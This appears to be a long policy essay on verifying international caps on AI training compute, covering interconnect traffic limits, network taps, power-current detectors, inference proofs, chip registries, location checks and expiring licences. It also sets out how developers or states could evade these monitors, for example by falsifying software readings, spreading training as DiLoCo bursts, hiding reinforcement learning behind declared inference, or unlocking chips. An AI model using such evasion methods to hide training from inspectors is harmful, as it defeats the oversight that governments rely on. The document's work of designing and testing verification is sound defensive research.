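In pretraining, the replicas of a model have to keep exchanging what they have learned. In inference, the use of a finished model, each copy answers its own users and needs nothing from the other copies. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. They assume that a training step takes 10 seconds and that the model serves users from groups of 72 chips:

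> training: 2 × 671 billion parameters × 2 bytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 270 GB/s
>
> inference: 72 chips × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB/s

Training needs nearly 200,000 times as much traffic between groups of chips as answering questions does. An interconnect limit caps that traffic at a level between what the two need. Chips within a group keep their fast links, because a large model is spread over dozens of chips even when it only answers questions.

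The idea goes back to a 2024 proposal for chips that can connect only to a fixed set of neighbours. The newer version needs no new chips, since software or network equipment can impose the limit on existing machines. AI companies already have a reason to develop such tools, because limits on outgoing traffic make it harder to steal a model's parameters. Anthropic's security measures include such limits.

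Estimates of how much traffic inference needs vary widely. The 1.4 MB/s above is for a very efficient group of chips running at full capacity. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on verification, instead divides the text Google processes each month by the number of chips Google owns, which gives about 20 kB/s for a rack equal to 100 H100s. The essay suggests a limit of 100 kB/s, which would be more than enough for an average rack but would hold a busy one to a small fraction of its capacity.

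### The July 2026 experiment

Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin tested the mechanism through a research training programme, supervised by Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement. They used two nodes with two A100 chips each, joined by a single 100-gigabit-per-second Ethernet link. A small program on each node counted the data passing through and reported the count every 15 seconds to a central database, which raised an alarm if traffic crossed a threshold.

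In the proposed procedure, the inspector supplies the monitoring program and sets a default limit. The owner installs the program, vouches that it covers every link between nodes, and can ask for a higher limit by showing that its services need one. The inspector reads the live figures or periodic reports.

The experiments included two training jobs, one on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and one on a smaller mixture-of-experts model, and three inference jobs, which summarized text, generated images and generated five-second videos. Another run trained the Llama model with DiLoCo, exchanging pseudo-gradients only every 500 steps, to imitate an owner trying to stay under the limit.

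| Job | Traffic between the two nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s, continuous |
| DiLoCo training | none most of the time, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Generating images | up to 700 kB/s |
| Generating text | about 10 kB/s |
| Proposed limit | 1 MB/s |

Ordinary training used at least 200,000 times as much bandwidth as generating text, close to the theoretical estimate. Generating images came much closer to the bandwidth limit. Generating videos was less of a problem because they take so long to compute that the chips send data only occasionally.

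DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still at least 150 times the limit and set off the alarm. Since a program that reports every 15 seconds can miss a short burst, Sarbakysh and Moskvin added an alarm for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. The hourly alarm is stricter than the limit, because a service that generated images at the peak rate for a full hour would send about 2.5 gigabytes and set it off. These thresholds would therefore need adjusting for real customers.

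### The margin for larger models

An alarm alerts inspectors to a violation, while a hard limit also slows it down. At 1 MB/s, the ordinary training job would need 116 days to send its 10 terabytes, compared with about 80 minutes at 2 GB/s. DiLoCo would need 28 hours to send its 100 gigabytes. If the DiLoCo job would otherwise have lasted about as long as the ordinary one, a hard limit would have slowed it roughly 20-fold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that reasonable limits would slow training about 100-fold, but their own DiLoCo test implies a smaller slowdown.

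For much larger models the factor is bigger, because the data to be exchanged grows with the model:

> 671 billion parameters × 2 bytes ÷ 1 MB/s ≈ 15.5 days per exchange

Pretraining DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size, takes about 235,000 steps. The transfers alone would take 10,000 years with an exchange at every step, or 20 years with an exchange every 500 steps, as in the DiLoCo test.

The best published compression narrows the gap between training and inference traffic. In the Covenant-72B run, each peer downloaded about 34 gigabytes of compressed updates after every 20 minutes of training. Under a limit of 1 MB/s, each download would have taken more than nine hours, and the run would have lasted around six years instead of about 80 days. That delay is still prohibitive, and the run reached only half of MIRI's cap. But Covenant's method cut traffic about nine times further than the original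 DiLoCo experiment did in 2023. Another improvement of perhaps 40 to 90 times would bring a training node's outgoing traffic down to the level of a busy inference rack, and a limit could no longer separate the two. Nobody knows whether that is possible without ruining the model.

Rahman's simulation also suggests that the proposed limit of 8 megabits per second would hinder training. Slowing the connections between nodes from 100 to 10 megabits per second made the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run about 90 times more expensive. However, his nodes were far smaller than the groups of chips in a modern data centre.

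An interconnect limit doesn't prevent training inside a single group of chips, which matters most for a low cap. The open project Marin planned to use 2.7×10^24 FLOP over about three months on 11 of Nvidia's 72-chip systems. At the same speed, one system could perform 10^24 FLOP in a year without sending anything to the others. Interconnect limits therefore can't enforce MIRI's cap on their own. They would work much better for a cap of 10^26 FLOP, because one system would need a century to reach it.

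### Downsides of the limit

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list many weaknesses in their monitor, and the worst is that an owner could easily falsify the readings. The monitor is software that runs on the owner's machines, so the owner controls both the measurement and the report. They think even an average developer, not just a government, could hide violations from it. Security hardware that verifies the software would help, and so would moving the limit onto separate network equipment. The engineering company Amodo has built a prototype of such equipment, which limits each tray of chips using network cards with their own processors.

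The monitor also covered only the main network connection and the links inside each machine. A real monitor would need to cover every network port, including those used to manage the servers. Even then, chips might communicate through channels that are hard to detect, such as physical side effects of their operation.

Loading a model is legal but exceeds the bandwidth limit. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s. Inspectors could allow rare bursts, or require models to come from a server they trust, after checking that the model is approved. Loading moves data in only one direction, whereas training replicas both send and receive, which helps inspectors tell the two apart.

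The assumption behind the limit holds for pretraining that changes every parameter of a model, but it may not hold for reinforcement learning or for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and so has much less to exchange. The limit also can't show which model a group of chips is running, so it would not reveal a company serving customers with a forbidden model.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install simple monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks, without spending money on hardware. The monitors' reports reveal almost nothing about customers or trade secrets, because they count data without recording its content. A company could adopt the limit voluntarily to show that it was keeping a promise, and a law could later require outside checks.

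Their tests were small, as they acknowledge. They used four chips on an ordinary network, whereas a commercial cluster may run a single model across dozens of chips, with inference software that uses optimizations the tests left out. They also didn't test the research experiments that take up much of AI companies' computing time, or other uses of AI chips such as weather simulation. I trust the broad result, a gap of several orders of magnitude, much more than the figure of 1 MB/s.

 

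### Recording the traffic and re-running samples

A network tap copies the data entering and leaving a group of chips, which lets inspectors check the content of the traffic and not just its volume. The most complete design comes from Naci Cankaya of MIRI. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes the hardest case, in which the United States and China inspect each other and each would steal the other's secrets if it could. His system works like this:

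1. Taps record everything that passes in and out of the servers.
2. The owner keeps the recordings. The inspector receives only hashes, short fingerprints that would no longer match if anyone later changed the data.
3. The inspector picks a random sample of the fingerprints, and the owner has to produce the matching recordings.
4. Computers in a sealed room with no outside connection check the recordings against the fingerprints and run the same work again.
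5. Only an answer in a format that both sides agreed beforehand leaves the room.

If the chips were really serving an approved model, running that model on the recorded questions should reproduce the recorded answers. Inspectors need to re-run very little, because a cheater has to escape every check. Suppose a fraction f of the outputs did not come from the declared model, and the inspector re-runs n of them:

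> chance of at least one mismatch = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With f at 0.1% and 5,000 samples, the chance is 99.3%.

The formula assumes that honest work always reproduces exactly, but small differences in the order of arithmetic can change an answer. The verification essay puts the unexplained share in current prototypes at about 1%. If 1% of honest outputs failed to match, 5,000 samples would contain about 50 mismatches from honest work, and five more from a cheater would not stand out. Cankaya worries that if governments can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, the checks will deter nobody, and that if they treat every bug as a violation, the agreement will collapse. He wants the two sides to test the system first, learn which false alarms are typical, and agree on how to investigate the rest.

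Neither side would have to trust a digital chip made by the other, because each would use its own hardware to check the fingerprints, and the only shared parts would be simple analogue components that both could inspect. But the design needs a lot of physical security, including controlled entry to the building, sensors for suspicious radio signals and sound, constant monitoring of the taps' cabling, and random inspections of the analogue components.

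Cankaya's design requirements are that the system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and take weeks or months to install. His paper is a working draft, and although two groups have built prototypes of physical taps, nobody has yet assembled the whole system.

### Measuring the electric current

Readings from a sensor outside the chip are harder for the owner to falsify than readings the chip reports about itself. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) placed a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in the current through a cable, around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference.

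One detector is trained only on recordings of permitted work and flags anything that doesn't match, so it needs no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the chip alternated between training and declared inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

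This looks much better than the power-based detector that the strongest disguise evaded in about one in seven runs, but the two results are hard to compare because the studies used different disguises and signals. Kimpson's detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held for each chip in a data centre with 10,000 chips, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. They would need a rule that combines signals from many chips or ignores isolated alarms.

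The detector depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. An incomplete recording is easy to spot. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. Secret training during the recording is harder to spot, because the detector then treats training as normal and can miss it later without raising any alarm on declared work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely, perhaps by re-running samples of the work with Cankaya's method while the coil is in place.

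### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof could replace the sealed room. The company first publishes a commitment to a model, which reveals nothing about the parameters but prevents the company from changing them unnoticed. For each answer, it can then produce a short proof that the committed model generated it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model.

The obstacle has been slow proof generation. Earlier systems needed hundreds of seconds per query even for small models with billions of parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic researchers announced a much faster system, FlashProve. According to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), it generates proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at 110 tokens per second on a single H100. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs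 could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

Proving is still much slower than answering. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put inference on a large model at up to about 10,000 tokens per second per chip, roughly 90 times faster than FlashProve's rate, although the two figures are for different models and partly different hardware. A company that had to prove every token would need many times more chips for the proofs than for its customers. Random sampling makes the cost manageable:

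> 1% of chips × 110 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 1 token in 9,000

A data centre that set aside one chip for proofs for every hundred chips serving users could prove about one token in 9,000. That is enough to catch an owner who regularly sends out something other than the declared model's answers.

But a proof covers only the answer it accompanies, so a company could honestly prove every sampled answer and still train on spare capacity. Proofs would need to be combined with a check that the declared work accounts for nearly everything the chips could have done, or with a limit on the data that can leave the chips.

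### The reinforcement-learning objection

Reinforcement learning undermines the assumption that training needs heavy traffic between chips. Most of the computation goes into generating attempts at problems. This is inference, and it can run on chips far from those that update the model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a government could therefore generate attempts on its declared chips, which would appear to be running ordinary inference, and update the model on a much smaller hidden stock.

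The essay considers a country that hides 5% of its chips and concludes that today's prototype inspection tools would barely slow training. The hidden chips could then draw on the work of 19 times as many declared chips, so the share of chips that escape the count would matter more than if the hidden chips could only work alone.

Reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model, so interconnect limits could still block new pretraining runs. In MIRI's draft, the objection applies most to the separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. A cheater could start from one of the dozens of downloadable models trained above MIRI's main cap.

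The essay proposes three additional checks, and considers any one of them probably enough to make training with current algorithms impractical:

| Check | What it establishes | Standard needed |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work or memory | Declared inference accounts for what the chips could have done | Over 95% of capacity |
| Memory wipes | Nothing but the declared model stays on the chips | Every few minutes |
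| Re-running outputs | The declared model wrote the answers | Less than 0.01% of traffic unexplained |

The 95% standard is based on the number of chips a country has hidden. A cheater that can divert less than 5% of its declared chips gains little beyond what its hidden chips can already do. The same reasoning would call for a stricter standard of about 98.5% if a country had hidden only 1.5% of its chips, the share that Plan A expects to go uncounted.

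Published prototypes fall well short of the other two standards. Re-running leaves a share of about 1% unexplained, which would have to drop a hundredfold. In Amodo's first test, wiping one rack's memory and proving it was wiped took about 24 hours and left part of the storage untouched. The essay's writer originally considered it an open question whether anyone could develop these checks at short notice, but after talking to more people now considers them feasible, with proof of memory and re-running the most promising.

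In 2026, Daniel Reuter and colleagues proposed another reply, restricting what each output may depend on. Inspectors would accept an output only if a fixed model could reproduce it from a small amount of input and computation. An answer based on a million tokens of input would pass. The result of training on a trillion tokens would depend on about a million times as much data, so it would fail by a wide margin. Breaking the run into small steps doesn't obviously help, because each step depends on the partly trained model, which is millions of times larger than an ordinary input. The proposal is new, and its usefulness depends on whether the accounting works in a real data centre.

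All these replies are about current algorithms. The essay estimates that developers would need at least a year to find ways around the three checks, unless AI systems greatly sped up the research. It identifies no fundamental reason why training must need more communication than inference. Scher and colleagues similarly consider MIRI's agreement as a whole technically sufficient today but expect it to weaken as development methods change.

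### Should verification start with inference only?

Many researchers want to start by proving that declared chips run only inference. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives this as an example of a claim that technology could make provable, and the AI Futures Project recommends verifying it first and permitted training later.

In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (1 December 2026), Lui cautions against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into this approach. She doesn't think the work is useless, and she doesn't want researchers to switch entirely to verifying training, which would mean checking, for example, that a run stays below an agreed number of FLOP. She considers verifying training arguably harder, but it would let some training continue, whereas inference-only checks support a complete pause.

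A compute cap permits training below a certain size, but inference-only checks would flag both permitted and banned runs. A treaty could solve this by confining all permitted training to a few closely inspected clusters and using inference-only checks everywhere else. That would work for a cap as low as MIRI's, but it would be much harder under Plan A, where about half of the world's chips would do legal AI research.

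David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that none of the verification tools is ready to deploy, so a treaty that paused training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With working verification tools, the data centres could turn back on. He expects that having the tools closer to ready would make a treaty cheaper and therefore more likely.

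AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a slowdown doesn't have to wait for this research. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with access to their buildings, internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. This would deal with the reinforcement-learning objection better than any traffic limit, since an inspector who can read the code doesn't need to guess from the traffic what the chips are doing. However, each country would expose its companies' most valuable secrets to its main rival, which Cankaya's design is meant to avoid. It is hard to say whether it is less realistic to expect governments to accept this exposure or engineers to finish the alternative in time.

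### Trials that are still needed

Sarbakysh and Moskvin would first repeat their experiment on better hardware, because this would take little effort and make the results more credible. Using full racks of current chips with fast links would show whether the gap between training and inference persists when a model runs across dozens of chips. The next step would be to try to defeat the system, which they have attempted only with one basic version of DiLoCo. They consider it critical to develop more secure monitors before anyone relies on them.

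They also want researchers to look for the worst cases on both sides of the traffic limit. Researchers would find the permitted commercial services that send the most data, such as image generation for many users at once, and record how often those services set off an alarm. They would also measure how much a model could improve through prohibited reinforcement learning or LoRA training while its traffic stays under the limit. An independent team could do this work under controlled conditions and publish the size of the improvement without the method.

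The other methods also need trials at scale. Kimpson's coil should run for months on hundreds of chips in a working data centre, where the number of false alarms would matter more than a slightly higher detection rate. Re-running samples needs a test with real customer traffic to show how far engineers can reduce the 1% of unexplained outputs. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss these techniques, including proofs, re-running and analogue sensors, so there are people who could carry out such trials. The most useful trial would combine several checks on the same racks, since a limit on traffic, a check on the answers and an account of the chips' capacity each cover something the others miss.

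## Registering, locating and licensing chips

Data centre checks no longer cover a chip once it leaves the building, so several proposals attach the control to the chip itself. A registry would record who owns each chip, and location checks would show roughly where it is. Each chip's licence would expire unless an authority renewed it. Under a "fixed set" design, a chip could exchange data at full speed only with a predetermined group of other chips.

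These controls would make smuggled and hidden chips much less useful. They would do less to constrain a developer who legally owns a few dozen chips at two addresses. The last two controls also need new hardware, so tens of millions of existing chips would go without them for years.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 such mechanisms into four grades of readiness. A mechanism graded "near-term" needs engineering but no basic research. The grades come from one researcher's reading of published work, so chip makers may have made progress they haven't published.

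| Control | Effect on a run split among small nodes | Works on chips already sold? | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Exposes a buyer who collects hundreds of chips | Yes, if owners declare them | Near-term |
| Location check | Shows the country, not the building or the job | Recent chips, if owners install software | Near-term in software, R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Offline licence | Disables smuggled chips and meters legal ones | Not securely | Requires R&D |
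| Fixed set | Very little | No | Speculative |

### Registries

A complete registry would follow each chip from the factory to the scrapyard:

1. The manufacturer gives the chip a serial number and burns a secret key into it. The registry stores a matching public key, which can confirm the chip's signature but cannot forge it.
2. Every company that sells the chip or builds it into a server records the buyer and the date.
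3. An owner who wants to move or resell the chip reports this first, and the new owner confirms that it arrived.
4. Inspectors witness the chip's destruction before the registry removes it.

Inspectors can then do what nuclear inspectors do with uranium and check whether the totals match:

> chips missing = chips made − chips in declared places − chips destroyed

Recording new chips should be manageable because so few factories make them, but tracking them afterwards is harder. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* says companies used to send employees to watch a production run and follow the crates to their destination, which was expensive and open to abuse. A key inside the chip makes checking cheaper because an inspector can send the chip a random number and see whether it returns the right signature.

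A registry would give auditors the records they need to spot an order split among several buyers. A single buyer with the 544 chips in Rahman's 34-node design would stand out, so the developer would need dozens of buyers with no visible connection. To expose such a split, the registry would have to list individual chips, whereas MIRI's lists only clusters above a certain size. Even then, a purchase of 32 chips, which could break MIRI's own cap, would look ordinary.

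A registry can cover existing chips without changing the hardware, but only if their owners declare them. The main threat is false paperwork, such as reports that working chips have died, which MIRI's draft includes measures against.

### Timing a chip's replies

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* explains how a regulator could check a chip's location without relying on what its owner reports. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

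> greatest possible distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

Suppose a chip registered in Japan answers a server in Tokyo in 6 milliseconds. The signal took at most 3 milliseconds each way, and signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. A reply over fibre from Shanghai, about 1,760 kilometres away, would take at least 17.6 milliseconds. Even if the signal travelled by radio at the speed of light, 300 kilometres per millisecond, the chip would be within 900 kilometres. The nearest point in China is about 1,100 kilometres from Tokyo, so the chip can't be in China.

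A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or its data may have taken a detour. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of 7,500. An owner can also delay replies on purpose, which makes the chip look farther away but never closer. Regulators would therefore have to treat a chip as unverified until it answers quickly enough.

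Based on trials with real network data, IAPS expects a location check that uses the full speed of light as its limit to often fail to clear legitimate chips, perhaps more than half the time. Placing more servers close to the chips would help. The method is also imprecise, with errors of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, so it works poorly near borders. Tim Fist of IFP told Reuters in May 2025 that the method would show which country a chip was in.

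Knowing a chip's country is valuable for export controls but much less so for a global compute cap. If the United States and China both joined a treaty, a chip in either country could be legal, and inspectors would need to know which building it was in and what it was doing. All 34 of Rahman's nodes could pass a location check. The checks would still reveal chips that had moved to a country outside the treaty, and inspectors could use them with a registry to list chips that had stopped responding.

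Engineers can add location checks to some existing chips because the H100 already has a secret key and protected circuits that can sign messages. The owner still has to install the software and keep it running. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware (the chip's built-in control software) is also probably too weak. The paper rates the feasibility of ping-based tracking as high, with a lead time of two to four years, but warns that it could need new chips.

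A timed reply shows where the key is, so if someone removed the key from a chip, another device could answer in its place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware rather than by a key. In small tests, their prototype recognized previously seen chips with up to 100% accuracy. The servers need protection too. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of them shifted the estimated location by about 700 kilometres.

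### Licences that expire

A licence can make a missing chip stop working, which neither a registry nor a location check can do. Anthony Aguirre's plan to cap compute relies on such licences. Ansari describes two designs, one from the think tank RAND called offline licensing and one by the researcher James Petrie. Combined, they work roughly like this:

1. The chip leaves the factory with an allowance, which falls as it works.
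2. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a random number and the owner sends it to the licensing authority. The owner can do this from another computer, so the chip never has to go online.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the number and returns it.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and restores the allowance. Because each number is new, the owner can't use an old licence again.

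In RAND's design, a chip falls to 1% of its normal speed if its licence expires. In Petrie's design, thousands of small security blocks would each stop part of the chip's logic. Selling chips with licensed features isn't new, since Intel already sells server processors with extra features that customers pay to unlock.

Licences would also measure how much work legal owners can do. In 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of full speed, one month's licence for an H100 would allow:

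> 2×10^15 FLOP/s × 40% × 30 days ≈ 2×10^21 FLOP

MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP therefore equals about 500 monthly licences. The two-node run needs 32 chips for two years, or 768 licences. An authority that inspected every owner who used at least 500 licences would find it, even though the purchase looked ordinary. But if two people each owned one node, each would use only 384 licences. The authority would then have to inspect much smaller owners or work out which of them were cooperating. A network of strangers who pool their hardware would be even harder to recognize.

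Offline licensing requires the strongest protection against tampering because owners can keep a chip in their own laboratory indefinitely. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Companies that want to avoid fees or reports will mostly look for software flaws, which current security techniques can largely prevent. Well-funded criminal groups could also attack the chip's power supply or study its electrical signals. States can cut into a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive.

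That last argument works much better for a high cap than for a low one. Rahman's run of 10^26 FLOP needs 75,000 chips, but an attacker would have to unlock only 32 to pass MIRI's cap. Licences for such a low cap would have to withstand attacks on individual chips, or at least ensure that attacks left marks inspectors could find. Ansari considers the second standard more realistic and compares it to the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

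The protection should take up little space on the chip. Petrie's design uses about 40,000 transistors for each security block:

> 10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million, or 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion

Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add defences against electrical attacks. A competing design, FlexHEG, puts one security processor inside a sealed enclosure and erases its keys if anyone breaks in. This design is easier to protect, but one successful attack defeats the whole system. Nobody has manufactured either design and tested it against physical attacks.

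Whoever issues the licences could also switch off another country's AI industry, or threaten to. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist this however the system is engineered, and says that how to divide the power among several governments is an unsolved design problem. Petrie and his colleagues suggest requiring approval from all or most of an agreed group of governments.

### Fixed sets

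Fixed sets would prevent someone from combining many small groups of smuggled chips into one large cluster. Each chip would hold a list of the other chips in its group and communicate at full speed only with those. The H100 already has fast links within a group, but no chip enforces a limit on traffic outside the group. One proposal, which grew out of a US Commerce Department request for comment, would keep that traffic below 1 gigabyte per second.

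A limit of one gigabyte per second would barely affect the distributed runs that worry MIRI, because that is 8,000 megabits per second and Rahman's nodes need less than 40. A much lower limit would slow training more, as the experiments with software limits in data centres suggest, but Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would block frontier training and still allow scientific computing.

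Like the software limits, fixed sets can't stop training inside a group, and the size of the group means they suit a cap much higher than MIRI's. Fixed sets would also have to limit every route out of the chip, including the ordinary computer that hosts it, and owners could not simply add this protection to chips they already have.

### American law and Nvidia's software

Congress has concentrated on smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether they have been diverted. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. The bill is one of three on chip security that Congress has considered adding to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

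The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement. The department could choose timed replies, on-site audits or statements from companies. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which might give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason.

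Even a strict version of the bill would do little to enforce a compute cap, since it wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft also excluded consumer hardware, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and left limits on performance to a later study. The bill would create part of a tracking system but no licences.

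The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Trade groups also want the technology validated at global scale before any law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a catch-22 because nobody can validate the technology at that scale without first deploying it.

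Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for locating its AI chips and was demonstrating it privately. The software cannot switch chips off, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*. By May 2026 Nvidia was offering it free as part of a service called Fleet Intelligence, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

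On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its tracking service, Fleet Intelligence. The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Even if each were twice as fast as an H100, that would be about 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents in the world in May. The service combines reply times with other data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Nvidia has shown that tracking works on ordinary hardware when customers cooperate, which is much easier than tracking chips that a government wants to hide.

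Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. The concern is understandable, since IAPS itself discusses chips that would stop working if nobody could verify their location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a related worry in the United States, that foreign buyers will stop buying American technology if they see it as a surveillance tool. A treaty would need servers and software that both sides could inspect. China would probably accept location checks more readily than licences, because a location check alone can't shut down its data centres.

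### The chips already sold

Licences and fixed sets would apply only to new chips. How quickly they would cover most of the world's hardware depends on how fast the stock grows and old chips retire:

> uncontrolled share after t years = ((1 − r) ÷ g)^t

Here r is the share of old chips that retire each year, and g is the factor by which the total stock grows. The table assumes that 30 million H100-equivalents exist today, that the first controlled chips ship in two years, and that every new chip after that is controlled. It also assumes that 10% of old chips retire each year, which is a guess somewhat below the 17% that Meta's failure rate would imply if every failure destroyed a chip.

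| Yearly growth of total stock | Uncontrolled when controlled chips first ship | Uncontrolled four years later | Share of total stock then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 million | 20 million | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 68 million | 44 million | 13% |
| 2 times | 120 million | 79 million | 4% |

Fast growth lowers the uncontrolled share but raises the number of uncontrolled chips, because more chips are sold before the controls are ready. The number matters more for a compute cap. Even in the lowest case, 20 million uncontrolled H100-equivalents would remain. If 10% of them were retired each year, it would take more than a century to get down to about 80, which is enough to reach MIRI's cap in a year.

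A treaty that limited chip production would make the uncontrolled share of chips fall more slowly. With no growth, two thirds of the stock would still be uncontrolled six years from now. Controls on new chips would also make old ones more valuable to anyone who wanted to cheat, so governments would still need to search for old chips, as Scher and colleagues propose.

Starting early would help a great deal. If the stock of chips doubles every year, each year of delay doubles the number of uncontrolled chips. Manufacturers could include licensing circuits now and leave them inactive until a treaty took effect, although buyers would have to trust that nobody would activate them before then.

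The timetable is tight even without delays. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to reach users. Counting from April 2026, when Ansari's paper came out, the process would end between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari expects that between about 2032 and 2036 chip production may spread to so many countries that governments can no longer impose such controls on every manufacturer. That range is rough, but production could spread this widely before the controls are in place.

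### Engineering research and tests

Onni Aarne of IAPS argues in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that the field needs better protocols, better physical protection and precise standards, since governments can't require a feature that nobody has defined. A useful standard would specify what attack a control must survive and how often it may fail for honest owners.

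**Registry.** Researchers need a reliable way to link each record to a physical chip, including chips already in use. Inspectors could test a registry by choosing serial numbers at random from factory records and giving owners two days to produce a signed reply from each chip. If every chip answers, the sample limits how many can be missing:

> highest plausible missing share ≈ 3 ÷ number of chips sampled

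If inspectors sampled 300 chips and found none missing, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% were missing overall. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 80 were missing out of 30 million, they would have to sample more than a million.

Location checks most need denser networks of servers and a way to identify chips that doesn't depend on an extractable key. An independent team could place chips at known sites in several countries, including sites near borders, and have specialists try to make them appear to be elsewhere. The results should include how often the system missed a false location and how often it failed to confirm a true one. Tee and Happel's chip fingerprints need a similar trial on thousands of chips of the same model, repeated after months of use.

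**Offline licences.** Engineers first have to manufacture a test chip with the licensing circuits. Security laboratories could then try to unlock a few dozen of them, with unrestricted access and separate budgets to represent a company, a criminal group and a state. The trial should measure the cost of unlocking each chip, whether inspectors can later tell which chips the laboratories opened, and how often chips are wrongly shut down. If licences renewed monthly and one renewal in a thousand failed, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have 100 slow ones every month, and a single slow chip can delay a whole training job.

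**Fixed sets.** Researchers have not measured how much each speed limit hampers training. They could train the same model with the best low-communication methods while lowering the limit in steps from 1 gigabyte per second, and record how much extra compute each step requires. They could also run scientific simulations and commercial services under the same limits. If no limit hampers training much more than it hampers these permitted uses, chip makers have little reason to build fixed sets.

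Nvidia could work with outside testers to find out which chip models already sold can run location software securely. The testers would install the software on each model, try to restore the older firmware, and check whether the server detected the change. The results would show how many of today's chips could be tracked under a treaty with a software update, and how many would need inspectors to find and guard them in person.

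## How serious critics and defenders judge the gap

Most people who have studied the gap agree that it exists, but they disagree about whether it defeats a compute cap, mostly because they have different caps and different cheaters in mind. Even perfect inspections wouldn't resolve all of the disagreement, since several critics object to compute caps themselves.

### Dean Ball on falling thresholds

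In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an early post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the American policy analyst Dean Ball argued that developers will keep finding ways to use less compute because they have to pay for it. He applied the argument to split training runs in autumn 2024, in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*.

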